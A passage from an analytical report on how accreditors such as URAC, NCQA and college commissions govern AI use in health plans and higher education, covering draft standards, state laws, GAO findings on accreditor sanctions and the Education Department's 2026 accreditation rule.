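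TimelyCare's account of its own review shows what URAC examined. The company provides counseling, medical care and a crisis line to students on more than 500 campuses. In TimelyCare's *Why URAC’s AI in Health Care Accreditation Matters*, it lists seven questions that the process covers:

- How does the organization evaluate an AI use before starting it?
- What could go wrong for patients, providers, privacy, equity or legal compliance?
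- Who oversees each system?
- How do staff learn what it is for and where its limits are?
- How does the organization monitor performance after launch?
- How can users report concerns?
- When can a clinician overrule the system?

These are good questions, but TimelyCare wrote the account for the colleges that buy its services. It doesn't name any tool that URAC examined, report any test results or describe any changes that URAC requested. It does acknowledge that accreditation doesn't mean AI is free of risk.

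Suppose a company like this used software to sort students' messages by urgency. The seven questions would establish who is responsible for the software and whether a counselor can move a message up the queue, but not how many urgent messages the software misses. To learn that, a reviewer would have to ask for the test data and know what a good result looks like.

TimelyCare (2026) says its accreditation runs until August 1, 2029. A company may replace or retrain its software several times in three years. URAC's standards require a yearly evaluation, but the company carries it out itself.

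### How NCQA is adding AI to health plan accreditation

NCQA has moved more slowly toward a program that will reach far more people. In March 2025 it asked for public comment on how to evaluate AI, covering monitoring, errors, bias and transparency. It received 108 comments. Commenters favored stricter checks for riskier uses and warned against overly prescriptive rules. NCQA also formed a working group of more than 30 organizations. Fierce Healthcare reports that the members include America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, and the American Academy of Family Physicians.

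NCQA (2025) published draft standards that October. They focus on AI uses that affect patients' safety or access to care in a health plan's utilization management (deciding whether to pay for treatment), care management for very sick members, and prediction of which members are at risk. Utilization management includes prior authorization, the approval a doctor needs before the insurer will pay.

Under the draft, a plan would document which uses of AI require human involvement. A governing body would approve each use before launch and review errors afterward. The plan would have to recheck a tool whenever its logic or underlying clinical guidelines changed, find the causes of poor performance, and have a process for telling members about critical errors. The plan would decide how often to monitor each tool, but NCQA asked commenters whether to set a minimum frequency for high-risk uses.

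The draft also bars software from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary. An appropriate clinical professional must make that decision, and a specialist in the same or a similar field must decide appeals. Unlike most of the standards described so far, this rule prohibits a particular use of AI rather than requiring a process for considering it.

NCQA planned to phase in the scoring. In 2027 plans would earn points for submitting evidence, regardless of its content. NCQA would set scoring thresholds in 2028, after seeing what plans submitted. This is a reasonable way to learn what evidence plans can produce, but in the first year it rewards paperwork. NCQA accreditation normally lasts three years, so a plan surveyed in late 2027 might not have the quality of its evidence scored until 2030.

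In June 2026 NCQA proposed a further requirement for utilization management. A plan would have to be able to explain the AI's output in each case, including the criteria and sources behind it (*Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards*, 2026). If software recommended refusing a back scan because the patient hadn't tried physical therapy, the plan would need to show that this was the reason and which records the software relied on. Anyone checking the file could then see whether the software had missed the therapist's notes.

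However, the proposal puts this requirement in the element on a plan's program description, so a plan might satisfy it with a well-written document. The requirement also came in a package designed mainly to reduce the burden of accreditation. Under one proposed cut, NCQA would stop checking a plan's clinical criteria for these decisions when the plan renews its accreditation. NCQA says it evaluates those criteria elsewhere and still expects plans to maintain them. But surveyors need to look at the criteria and the AI together, because software that consistently applies a bad rule will produce explanations that look sound.

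By mid-2026 NCQA was selling a $395 course on its AI standards. NCQA's *Health Plan Accreditation 201* confirms that the standards apply to surveys from July 2027. NCQA also recruited health plans for a paid program of about eight months on using AI in prior authorization. According to its *Prior Authorization*, participants evaluate their current AI use and compare their performance with their peers'. The course raises little concern because it is open to everyone, but the longer program is closer to consulting, since NCQA will be helping some plans with the same AI that its surveyors will later judge.

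NCQA has also begun to use AI in its surveys. NCQA's *2026 HPA Policy Updates* (2025) describes software that searches a plan's documents for evidence of compliance, which NCQA says will only support its surveyors. The software should save them time, but it will probably work best on documents that use the standard's wording, which are the easiest for a plan to produce without changing its practices.

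### How state law can make the standards binding

Health plans often have little choice about accreditation. Section 1399.871 of the California Health and Safety Code required them to hold NCQA accreditation by January 1, 2026, except those that contract with the state's Department of Health Care Services. Plans must "have and maintain" accreditation, so when NCQA adds AI standards, California plans will have to meet them well enough to stay accredited, even without a new vote by the legislature.

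States also rely on accreditors to avoid duplicate work. NCQA offers a module for plans in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and a state that requires the module can use NCQA's findings instead of doing a similar review itself. Some states also require accreditation of the companies that approve or refuse treatment on insurers' behalf, or accept it in place of some of their own checks. URAC accredits such companies, and Griffin told the legislators that state laws and regulations refer to accreditation as a supplement to their patient protections.

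A state that recognizes URAC's accreditation for utilization management does not automatically require URAC's AI accreditation. Arkansas Blue Cross and Blue Shield (2026) announced in June that it and three related organizations had earned URAC accreditation for utilization management and case management, but none of the eight holders of the AI accreditation is an insurer. To reach insurers, URAC would have to move its AI standards into the programs that states already recognize, or persuade states to recognize the AI accreditation as well. NCQA avoided this problem by building its AI standards into health plan accreditation.

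Some states regulate these decisions directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying care as medically unnecessary and leaves the decision to a physician or another qualified professional. NCQA's draft rule is very similar, so in California accreditation would mainly add regular inspections to a duty that plans already have. In states without such a law, the rule would create a new duty, but only for plans that need or want the accreditation.

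A doctor can satisfy both rules by signing whatever the software recommends. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and the plan's doctors agree with 998. That could mean that the software is excellent or that the doctors aren't reading the files. A surveyor could find out by giving 50 of the refused cases to an outside doctor who hasn't seen the software's recommendations. If that doctor would have approved ten of them, the plan's review is failing, even though a doctor signed every refusal. NCQA's draft includes no such test, but it would be a small addition for an organization that already reviews case files.

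### Fast revision and lenient rivals

Griffin argues that an accreditor can revise its standards faster than a government can revise regulations, which matters because AI changes quickly. He told Fierce Healthcare that URAC could update its standards immediately and notify every accredited organization if a safety problem emerged. He also expected to make some changes within the first few months of accrediting organizations.

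URAC did write its program quickly, launching it about eight months after Trump rescinded the Biden order. NCQA has been slower, and will have taken about three years to get from its first request for comments to scoring the content of plans' evidence. California's ban on AI refusals was in force before that first request. Griffin cited his count of 38 states that enacted AI measures in 2025 to show that companies face a patchwork of laws, but the figure also shows that legislatures can act quickly.

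NCQA was probably slower than URAC because more depends on its standards. A voluntary program with eight holders can change quickly with few complaints. Plans that could lose the right to operate in a state will want notice, consultation and time to prepare, as they would with a regulation. Accreditation's speed advantage over regulation therefore shrinks as its standards become binding, though it may still be faster for small revisions, such as adding a test for a new kind of tool.

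Accreditors can also weaken standards quickly. NCQA's *Latest News* lists changes to survey scoring in April 2025 that followed presidential executive orders. An accreditor may have good reasons for such a change, but can make it without a legislature's approval, and patients are unlikely to hear about it.

Competition among accreditors adds to this risk. AI vendors can choose between URAC's program and one from DirectTrust, which accredited the software company ZeOmega in July 2026, according to ZeOmega (2026). A vendor that wants accreditation for marketing has reason to choose the easier review, and its customers can't readily tell which one is easier. URAC's announcements name the organizations that passed but don't give the number that failed. The best evidence on whether organizations seek out lenient accreditors comes from colleges and is discussed below.

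Competition hasn't stopped accreditors from adding AI standards. Periop Leader's *AAAHC’s new v45 Standards ‘elevate’ AI governance in ambulatory care* (2026) reports that AAAHC, the outpatient accreditor, added AI governance to the standards for all its accreditation and certification programs in August 2026. AAAHC describes the new standards as expectations for governance, not regulation of specific technologies. An accreditor can add such standards without losing many customers, because writing a policy and appointing a responsible manager costs far less than running local tests with a minimum score or having refused cases independently reread.

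California names a single accreditor, NCQA, which keeps insurers from shopping among accreditors but leaves the state with no alternative if NCQA lowers its standards or raises its fees. A state could instead accept any accreditor whose standards include a few requirements written into law. For insurers, the law might require that a clinician decide every refusal, that the insurer explain the AI's role in each case, and that an outside doctor review a sample of cases. Accreditors could then compete on price and service, and could revise their other standards as often as they liked.

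## What college accreditors require about AI

A college without a recognized accreditor has no access to federal student aid, so college accreditors have at least as much power over their members as NCQA has over health plans in California. They have used very little of that power to regulate AI. Most of their AI rules written since late 2024 cover how colleges and reviewers may use AI to prepare or read accreditation documents. Some accreditors also advise colleges on using AI with students, and much of that advice encourages colleges to use it more. None of the texts described below explicitly requires a college to test software that screens applicants, grades papers or flags students who may fail.

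### Who writes the standards

NECHE (2026), the New England commission, describes itself as "voluntary, non-profit, self-governing". Like the other college commissions, it is a membership body, so colleges endorse the standards they must meet, and staff from other member colleges conduct the reviews. According to NECHE (2025), its members endorsed new standards on December 12, 2025, and the commission approved them the following week. *Review of Standards and Evidence Expectations* describes a similar process at the Middle States Commission on Higher Education (MSCHE), which has more than 500 member institutions. The institutions' presidents could vote on new standards in spring 2026, before the commission made the final decision in June.

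In peer review, an admissions director from another college knows what a careful admissions process looks like, which an outside inspector might not. But that director's own college may use the same AI software, and the college's president has a vote on any rule about that software.

### Rules on accreditation documents

The Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC) endorsed a guideline called *Artificial Intelligence in Accreditation* in December 2024. (The commission has since become the Commission on Colleges and Universities, according to AACRAO's *Start from Yes*, a joint statement on transfer credit.) Under the guideline, colleges may use AI to draft their reports, but they are "attesting to the veracity" of whatever they submit. They should use only private platforms that don't train on uploaded material, because reports can contain financial details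 and student records. Reviewers may not upload a college's documents to AI tools that would expose the files to outsiders, and review committees should not use AI assistants to summarize their meetings.

Other accreditors let reviewers use AI somewhat more. The western commission's policy, described in WSCUC's *Commission Policy Updates* (2024), lets reviewers use commission-approved tools to organize and summarize material, but not "to draw conclusions". CAHME (2026), which accredits degree programs in health care management, also lets its site visitors make limited use of approved tools. NAAB (2026), the architecture accreditor, added a provision on AI use to its accreditation procedures in August.

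MSCHE's *Policy and Procedures* announced a similar AI policy in 2025. eCampus News' *Accreditation’s AI reckoning* reports that the policy requires AI use to be lawful, ethical, transparent and secure, and holds colleges responsible for the accuracy of accreditation materials they create with AI.

New England's version was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. NECHE's *August 2026 Policy Revisions* (2026) invited comments until September 11, ahead of a decision that month, and the commission does not appear to have announced the outcome by early December. The proposed text, NECHE's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Accreditation Process*, would require a college that used AI to write its self-study (the report it prepares about itself before a review) to disclose this in the introduction. It also reminds colleges that binding standard 3.12, on data security and privacy,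 applies when they use AI for these reports.

*News from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation* (2025) lists five AI principles from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), which speaks for accreditation nationally. They call for human control of decisions, verifiable data, transparency, security, and reliable systems that "an authoritative source" has vetted. CHEA calls the principles "suggested guidance", and they cover AI in accreditation and in the recognition of accreditors. They do not cover colleges' admissions software, for which the vetting principle would be demanding because few colleges could name such a source.

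These rules matter because a self-study is supposed to make a college examine itself, and SACSCOC warns that relying on AI to write it could reduce that benefit. Sutherland (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *How AI is Rewriting the Accreditation Story* that AI can help colleges that have too many documents and too few people to analyze them. Both are probably right, but AI also makes it easier to meet requirements superficially. A college that has never discussed its dropout rate can now produce twenty fluent pages about it in an afternoon, so reviewers should give less weight to the prose and more to interviews and raw data.

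The same problem affects the student work that colleges offer as evidence of learning. The eCampus News article argues that governing AI-assisted documents is "only the beginning", because a polished essay no longer proves that a student did the thinking. It says accreditors should ask whether colleges have changed how they assess students, for example by adding oral defenses.

### Advice on using AI in the college

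SACSCOC's *Good Practices in the Use of Generative AI*, published in June 2025, goes beyond accreditation documents. It suggests that the chief information officer decide which tools the college permits, the chief academic officer guide faculty on AI in their courses, and each department set rules for students' work. It also says that institutions "must actively assess and mitigate algorithmic biases". If that sentence were in a standard, a review team could ask a college to prove that its software treats applicants fairly. But SACSCOC describes the document as "food for thought", so colleges don't have to follow it.

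SACSCOC is mostly enthusiastic about using AI to monitor students. It recommends software that tracks attendance, assignments, logins and even "sentiment in discussion forums" to predict who may fail, and suggests using AI to detect stress or burnout. It advises colleges to have human advisors work alongside these systems and to keep their privacy policies up to date, but it doesn't explain how a college would find out whether the alerts are accurate. A student who downloads the readings on Monday and studies offline all week would look disengaged in the login data, and a student writing in a second language might seem upset in a forum. An unneeded call from an advisor does little harm, but missing a student who is about to drop out does more, and a college can't know how often it misses one unless it checks.

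The accreditors' joint statement on transfer credit encourages colleges to use AI even more strongly. The Council of Regional Accrediting Commissions (C-RAC) released it on October 6, 2025, when it represented seven commissions that accredit nearly 3,000 institutions. MSCHE left the council in September 2026, citing a preference for broader partnerships (MSCHE, 2026). *Accreditors Encourage AI Use to Boost Credit Transfer Process* (Palmer, 2025) reports that more than half of students who try to transfer credits say they lose some. The accreditors hope that AI can match courses between colleges faster and more generously.

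Palmer notes that C-RAC's statement on AI "isn't a mandate". Its main purpose is to stop colleges from using accreditation as an excuse not to adopt AI. MSCHE's *C-RAC Releases Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) quotes the central line, that accreditation is "never a reason to not implement" AI for evaluating what students have learned. HLC's *Accreditors Back Use of AI in Credit Transfer Evaluations* quotes the one condition, that the tools be "transparent, accountable, and unbiased". The statement is reasonable, because many students lose a semester or more under the present system. But the accreditors could have asked colleges that adopt these tools to let students appeal to a person, and to count how often the appeals succeed.

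### Requirements that could bind a college

Only two of the texts might oblige a college to do something about its own use of AI. The stricter one, the *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) of the Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training (ACCET), says that ACCET's institutions "must" adopt internal policies on AI and "provide documentation demonstrating the oversight of AI use when requested". A broad reading would let a review team ask about any AI tool a school uses, including one that grades tests.

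The narrow reading is more likely correct. The document's stated purpose is to protect the reports that schools submit to ACCET for review, and the policies it requires must follow principles written largely for that process. In a September 2025 report on its decisions, ACCET (2025) described the document as "guidance" on AI "in accreditation activities". Even under the broad reading, a school could comply by writing a short policy and recording who approved each tool.

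The other candidate is the new edition of MSCHE's standards, which took effect on July 1, 2026. MSCHE's *Standards for Accreditation and Requirements of Affiliation* has five standards, and none of them mentions AI. It does appear in three places in the examples of evidence listed under them:

- Information security, where AI is one of several topics that a college's protocols might cover.
- Professional development for faculty, where "AI Literacy" is an example of suitable training.
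- Guidance to students and faculty on the "acceptable and ethical use of AI" in teaching and coursework, along with ways to protect academic integrity.

These items fall somewhere between advice and requirements. MSCHE describes them as evidence that colleges "commonly provide", and a college may explain why an item doesn't apply and offer something else. But a college with no AI guidance for students would have to justify the gap to a team of its peers, and most colleges would rather write the guidance. This could affect many colleges. ACAHM, which accredits acupuncture and herbal medicine programs, cites a 2025 study by EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, that found fewer than 40% of institutions had formal policies on acceptable use of AI.

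The effect will be slow, however. Colleges that begin their self-studies in or after fall 2026 are the first to use the new edition for a full review, and their visits will take place in 2029–30 or later.

### Program accreditors

Accreditors of single programs could go further, because they know what AI does in their field. But ABET, which accredits engineering and computing programs, says it "will not prescribe whether or how" programs govern AI, citing the autonomy of institutions. It does require qualified staff to verify any information that goes into a review, and its commissions may add AI topics to what engineering students must learn.

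ABET has stricter rules for itself. It says it will evaluate the AI in its administrative work for accuracy and bias before using it, and will monitor it afterward. The American College of Radiology plans to ask imaging centers to do something similar. ABET evidently thinks these checks are feasible and worthwhile, which makes it harder to argue that they would burden an engineering school that uses AI to grade exams.

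The health-related accreditors that have published texts on AI also only give advice. ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2025) offers considerations for organizations that run courses for practicing clinicians. ACAHM "encouraged" its schools to set clear rules and advised against disciplining a student solely on the basis of software that detects AI-written work, advice that the larger commissions omit. There are many other program accreditors, and those for business, law and medical schools may be stricter.

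### Which uses of AI the texts reach

The table sorts the accreditors' texts by what a college might do with AI.

| Use of AI | Closest text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or rejecting applicants | None by name | General standards only |
| Grading | MSCHE, guidance on ethical use by faculty in teaching | Example of evidence |
| Detecting AI-written work | ACAHM, detectors should not decide alone | Advice |
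| Advising and early warning | SACSCOC, in favor | Advice |
| Watching for stress or burnout | SACSCOC, in favor | Advice |
| Evaluating transfer credit | C-RAC's joint statement, in favor | Advice |
| Handling student data | MSCHE, security protocols that cover AI | Example of evidence |

Accreditors have some good reasons for holding back. Colleges differ enormously, professors expect to decide how to teach and grade, and a detailed rule written in 2025 would already look dated. But these reasons are much stronger for the classroom than for admissions or monitoring. Students can complain if a professor grades badly with AI, but applicants rejected by software may never learn that it was involved.

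### A college that screens applicants with AI

Suppose a college accredited by the Middle States Commission on Higher Education (MSCHE) receives 12,000 applications and buys software that scores them. Staff read the 5,000 with the highest scores, and the college rejects the other 7,000 unread. MSCHE's standards don't mention this kind of software, but a review team could apply several general provisions to it.

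The admissions section fits best. Its examples include "ethical" admissions practices and "regular evaluation of admissions practices", with follow-up on the results. The team could reasonably ask how the college knows that the scores work. A good answer would be that experienced readers reviewed a random 200 of the 7,000 rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they would have admitted 14 of them (7%), the college probably turned away about 490 applicants it wanted, though with this sample size the true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 800. The college could then lower the cutoff or drop the software. A poor answer would be that the admissions office reviews its policy every summer, but the standards don't specify which answer is good enough.

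The team could also ask whether the software rejects some groups of applicants more often than others. MSCHE lists anti-discrimination policies as evidence under its ethics standard, and an admissions profile broken down "as appropriate to mission", which leaves the choice of groups largely to the college. Reviewers may be reluctant to ask for rejection rates by race, because MSCHE has removed its diversity criteria and an April 2025 executive order threatens accreditors over diversity programs.

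If a vendor runs the software, the provisions on outsourcing "key business functions" might apply. They mention contracts and regular evaluation, but their examples are functions such as procurement and human resources, so the team would have to argue that screening applicants is a similar function. Of these provisions, only the one on security mentions AI. The team could use it to ask whether applicants' essays are safe from a data breach, but not whether the software judged them fairly.

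Teams from other accreditors would have less specific text on AI to apply. A SACSCOC team could borrow questions from the good practices document but would have to base any finding on the accreditor's general standards. An ACCET team could demand records of oversight if the commission accepted the broad reading of its guidelines.

This helps only if the review team knows about the software. The college writes its own self-study and chooses most of the evidence, and MSCHE's examples of evidence don't include an inventory of AI tools. The reviewers might find out only by asking an admissions officer how many of the applications a person reads.

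MSCHE could fix much of this without a new standard. In 2025 it issued guidance on accelerated degrees and on credit for prior learning. It could issue similar guidance saying that colleges that use software to rank or reject applicants should compare the results with human readers' decisions every year. Its members have already endorsed regular evaluation of admissions, so they would find it hard to call this a new burden. It is more doubtful that review teams would act on a poor result, because accreditors have been slow to act against colleges with far more obvious failings.

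## How college accreditors missed failing colleges

The best-known failure by a college accreditor was that of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which kept two for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, accredited despite widespread findings of fraud and very low graduation rates, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*. An accreditor that misses problems of this size is unlikely to notice admissions software that turns away good applicants. But a federal study found that accreditors of mostly public and nonprofit colleges did tend to penalize weak results, while accreditors of mostly for-profit colleges did not.

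### A penalty too heavy to use often

The federal government spent more than $136 billion on student aid in fiscal year 2013, according to GAO's *Higher Education* (2014), and a college that loses its accreditation loses access to that money. For-profit colleges had to earn only 10% of their revenue from other sources, so some could hardly survive without the aid.

Suppose a college with 2,000 students gets 70% of its revenue from federal aid, and its accreditor learns that half of its students drop out in their first year. Withdrawing accreditation would probably close the college within months and leave students in debt, with credits that other colleges may not accept. Doing nothing would let another class enroll and drop out. Either choice hurts students, but people will blame the accreditor more for the closure. A representative of one accreditor told GAO that policymakers complain that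 accreditors rarely terminate a college's accreditation, but that people in the region may call a termination too punitive.

Accreditors mostly use lighter penalties than termination, such as warnings, probation and "show cause" orders, which ask a college to demonstrate why it should keep its accreditation. GAO counted at least 984 sanctions against 621 colleges, about 8% of all member colleges, from October 2009 to March 2014. Accreditors put 328 colleges on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66, fewer than 1%. Most of those 66 colleges (45) had already received another sanction during the period.

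The lighter penalties are hard for students to interpret. The Center for American Progress (2016), a left-leaning think tank, found that accreditors use different terms for similar problems, and that some give a sanctioned college a short deadline while others treat the sanction as the start of a long effort to improve. An accreditor would almost certainly use one of these penalties against a college that managed AI badly.

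### ACICS, Corinthian and ITT Tech

ACICS once accredited hundreds of schools. Corinthian collapsed in 2015 and ITT Tech in 2016. ACICS was not the only accreditor involved, since the Center for American Progress reports that Congress and regulators were scrutinizing Corinthian's "accreditation agencies," in the plural.

According to GAO, volunteers mostly from other member schools usually checked a school's self-study and visited the school. A board that included representatives of member schools then made the accreditation decision. Accreditors of for-profit schools often also had numerical benchmarks, such as pass rates on licensing exams.

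This process can find disorganized colleges but is poorly suited to finding dishonest ones. Suppose a college reports that 80 of its last 100 graduates found jobs in their field, which meets the accreditor's benchmark. A review team that checks only the reported rate will pass the college. If the team called 40 of those 80 graduates, and 12 said they had never had such a job, it would estimate the true rate at about 56%. An accreditor that accepts a college's own figures on its AI tools would have the same weakness.

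Some of the charges against ACICS concern much simpler checks. Student Defense (2022), a legal group that represents students, said that ACICS had accredited a school that didn't exist, which a site visit should have revealed. In January 2021, Department of Education staff reported that ACICS had failed to show that it could effectively evaluate schools, monitor them and enforce its standards.

The government took almost six years to remove ACICS for good. A senior Education Department official ended its recognition on September 22, 2016, and with it ACICS's role as a gatekeeper for federal aid (Cooley, *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*, 2016). ACICS appealed, and Education Secretary John King upheld the decision that December. According to the department's history of the case, ACICS then sued, and in March 2018 a federal court sent the case back to the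 department to consider new evidence. Secretary Betsy DeVos restored recognition that year. A 2021 staff report and a bipartisan advisory committee both recommended ending it again, and Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten made the final decision to do so on August 19, 2022.

By then ACICS accredited only 27 schools with 3,800 students, according to the department's count in Ferguson (2022). The other schools it had accredited had closed, found another accreditor or given up accreditation. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable interpretation of the criteria, but it dissolved instead of appealing.

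The department shares the blame. In 2014, before either chain collapsed, GAO found that the department did not consistently consider accreditors' sanction records when deciding whether to renew their recognition. Ending an accreditor's recognition is also a heavy penalty, because all of its colleges have 18 months to find a new accreditor or lose federal aid.

### Whether sanctions follow weak results

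GAO also tested whether accreditors were more likely to terminate colleges or put them on probation when their students did badly. On each measure, it compared colleges near the weak end with colleges near the strong end, such as those at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The table shows where it found a statistically significant difference. Regional accreditors had 3,134 members, 96% of them public or nonprofit. National accreditors, which included ACICS, had 3,719 members, 83% of them for-profit.

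| Sign of a weak college | Regional accreditors sanctioned more | National accreditors sanctioned more |
|---|---|---|
| High loan default rate | Yes | No |
| Low graduation rate | Yes | No |
| High dropout rate | Yes | No |
| Low share of students returning for a second year | Yes | No |
| Many borrowers pausing loan payments | No | No |
| Poor financial health (private colleges only) | Yes | Yes |

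For both groups combined, colleges with weak student outcomes were no more likely than other colleges to face probation or termination, except those with high default rates. These results held after adjusting for students' income, race, age and part-time status.

A lack of statistical significance does not prove that national accreditors ignored student outcomes. Terminations are rare, which makes small differences hard to detect, and the federal graduation rate counts only first-time, full-time students. Accreditors can also turn away weak applicants or monitor members more closely, neither of which appears in sanction data. Still, it would be surprising to find no significant difference on any of the five student measures if national accreditors had been paying close attention to them.

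Both kinds of accreditor acted on financial weakness, partly because it is easier to measure than academic quality. They could read audited financial statements, and one national accreditor employed a full-time financial analyst. Accreditors told GAO that academic quality has few comparable indicators. In 127 terminations and probations in fiscal year 2012, accreditors cited finances in 75, academic quality in 61, and both in some.

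Numerical standards alone did not ensure that accreditors caught failing colleges. National accreditors often set their own numerical standards for student outcomes, while regional accreditors typically let colleges define academic quality. Yet the regional accreditors' sanctions matched the federal data better. GAO's results don't show why, but the national accreditors may have been measuring other things, such as job placement, or relying on figures that colleges calculated themselves.

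Little new evidence has appeared since. In a later study, experts told GAO that academic quality is hard to measure in fields without licensing exams. Some suggested protecting accreditors from lawsuits by colleges, or letting the department set standards for student achievement. The law forbids the department to set such standards, and the department has asked Congress to lift the ban. GAO's 2019 testimony, *Higher Education*, still cited the agency's 2014 finding.

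This suggests that accreditors are most likely to enforce AI requirements that produce a number they can check, such as the share of applicants rejected by AI that human readers would have admitted. The number would be more reliable if the accreditor chose the sample and the readers.

### Peer review, fees and the accreditors' reply

Colleges pay dues to their accreditors, so an accreditor loses income when it expels a member. Colleges also supply most of the volunteers who review other colleges, and a reviewer whose own college graduates 35% of its students may hesitate to condemn one that graduates 30%.

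These incentives can't explain the whole record, because accreditors that shared them behaved very differently. Two accreditors sanctioned fewer than 2% of their members during GAO's study, while another sanctioned 41%. Regional accreditors also relied on dues and peer review, yet they responded to weak student outcomes. Fees may matter most to accreditors of for-profit chains, because expelling one company means losing many members at once. This is a plausible explanation for ACICS, but GAO did not test it.

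Accreditors and their defenders reply that accreditation was never meant to protect consumers. It began as a way for colleges to judge and improve one another, before Congress made it a condition of federal aid. An official at an accreditors' association told GAO that some accreditors would rather help a college improve its programs than sanction it. Under the federal system, states handle students' complaints and the Education Department polices the use of aid money.

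The reply is reasonable for fraud, which volunteers on a short visit are badly equipped to investigate. It is much weaker for low graduation rates, because accreditors are the part of the system responsible for academic quality, and the Higher Education Act requires them to have a standard on student achievement. Congress also tried to fix this more than 20 years before Corinthian and ITT Tech collapsed. According to Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First*, a 1991 Senate report called for "drastic reform" in some areas, and a 1992 law strengthened the accreditors' gatekeeping role and increased the emphasis on student outcomes.

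The Department of Education's new accreditation rule aims to reduce peer influence. *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (Penn Hill Group, 2026) summarizes the August proposal, and *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the department adopted it in October with "no substantive changes". Accreditors will no longer have to use peer review or self-studies, and members of their decision-making bodies may not vote on standards that affect a college they work for. Read literally, the voting restriction would stop a college president on a commission from voting on almost any general standard, including one on AI. It would reduce conflicts of interest but also exclude some of the people who know best how colleges work.

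### Leaving for another accreditor

A college that dislikes its accreditor's decisions can try to switch to another accreditor. Regional accreditors used to have separate territories, which left most public and nonprofit colleges with little choice. The Education Department removed these territories from its regulations in a 2019 rulemaking, according to Ropes & Gray's *New Executive Order Seeks to Reform Accreditation of Higher Education* (2025).

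Critics of the older accreditors think more competition will help. Nicholas Kent, the department's top higher education official, said that accreditors had "effectively served as a cartel" to protect their own interests, as Blake (2026) reports in *Trump's Accreditation Overhaul Finalized*. GAO's results are a reason to doubt that competition makes accreditors stricter. The regional accreditors, which had territories, punished weak student outcomes, while the national accreditors, which could compete for the same schools, did not. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups accredited very different colleges.

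President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Reforming Accreditation To Strengthen Higher Education* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes accreditors as too lenient because they approve colleges with low graduation rates and degrees that don't pay off. It also says they demand too much, particularly on diversity, and intrude on the authority of states. The order tells the Education Department to recognize new accreditors and make switching easier, so that colleges need not follow standards "antithetical to institutional values and mission". Easier switching helps colleges avoid demands they object to, but it could also make accreditors more lenient.

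Until the new rule takes effect on July 1, 2027, a college needs the department's approval to change accreditors and generally can't move within two years of probation or a similar sanction. The rule removes the need for approval, but the department can still object if a college is evading oversight or misrepresenting itself. A college on probation may also add a second accreditor, because the department can no longer refuse on the basis of probation alone. A college in trouble could therefore join a more lenient accreditor and later drop the stricter one.

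Bob Shireman, an education official under President Obama, warned that letting colleges switch accreditors easily could turn oversight into "whack a mole" (Henderson, 2026, *College Accreditation Rule Finalized*). The American Council on Education and 46 other higher education groups had objected that the rule could add paperwork and weaken colleges' independence.

New accreditors are already forming:

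- The Commission for Public Higher Education, founded in 2025 and backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, made its first decision in October 2026, when it approved Florida Polytechnic University. Public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas have said they will switch to it, according to Henderson.
- The National Association for Academic Excellence gained five independent colleges as founding members the same month, according to Knott (2026), in *5 Independent Colleges Sign Up for New Accreditor*. The College Fix's *Five colleges form new accreditor focused on ‘freedom of inquiry’* (2026) describes it as a rival to accreditors that emphasize diversity.

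In its interpretive rule of February 2026, the department blamed the earlier shortage of new accreditors largely on a requirement that they operate for two years before seeking recognition. The October rule removes that requirement.

These moves are mostly about politics and governance, not about escaping a sanction for poor teaching. The idea of a Florida accreditor also predates the current dispute. *SACSCOC Draft Principles Reveal CPHE is Not the Only Threat* (Rainwater, 2026) traces it to a 2011 presentation in which the president of Florida State University discussed creating an alternative accreditor or making the existing one focus more on results. A state could want a stricter accreditor for its own colleges, but a governor who backs both the colleges and their accreditor can pressure both, which makes it harder for the accreditor to criticize state policy.

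### Adding a requirement when colleges can leave

Colleges can switch accreditors, which limits how much an accreditor can require, but one modest requirement probably won't drive many away. Suppose an accreditor requires colleges that screen applicants with software to have people check a sample of rejections, which costs each college $20,000 a year. Moving to a rival without the rule might cost a college $250,000 in staff time and a new review, which would take more than 12 years of savings to recover.

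An accreditor is more likely to drop an AI rule under pressure from colleges that already want to leave, or from large groups of colleges that act together. If a state system with 20 universities is unhappy about diversity or governance, it can add the AI rule to its complaints. The accreditor may then drop the rule to keep the system, even though the rule was never the main problem. Switching will also become easier, because accreditors are to develop common templates under the new rule for colleges that want to move.

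The Department of Education's accreditation rule leaves accreditors less room to add requirements of their own. According to Henderson, it adds more than 20 requirements that accreditors must apply to colleges, including on student outcomes and intellectual diversity. Penn Hill Group writes in its summary that accreditors must also avoid unnecessary burdens and will face new conditions on any additional standards. After the department finalized the rule, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education announced in November that it would review its accreditation standards (Cherukuri, 2026, *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule*).

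If all accreditors adopted the same AI standard, no college could escape it by switching to another accreditor. But the new rule states that federal recognition gives accreditors no protection from antitrust law and doesn't authorize them to act collectively. The legal risk of agreeing on a sensible safeguard may be small, but accreditors will probably be cautious because a senior official has just called them a cartel.

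A safer route is to use the standard on "recruiting and admissions practices" that the Higher Education Act already requires every recognized accreditor to have. The Education Department must check that accreditors apply their standards consistently, so when it renews an accreditor's recognition, it could ask how the accreditor applies this one to software that rejects applicants. The department can't dictate the answer, but a college that switched accreditors would still face the standard, and its new accreditor would have to answer the same question.

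## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and auditors paid by their clients

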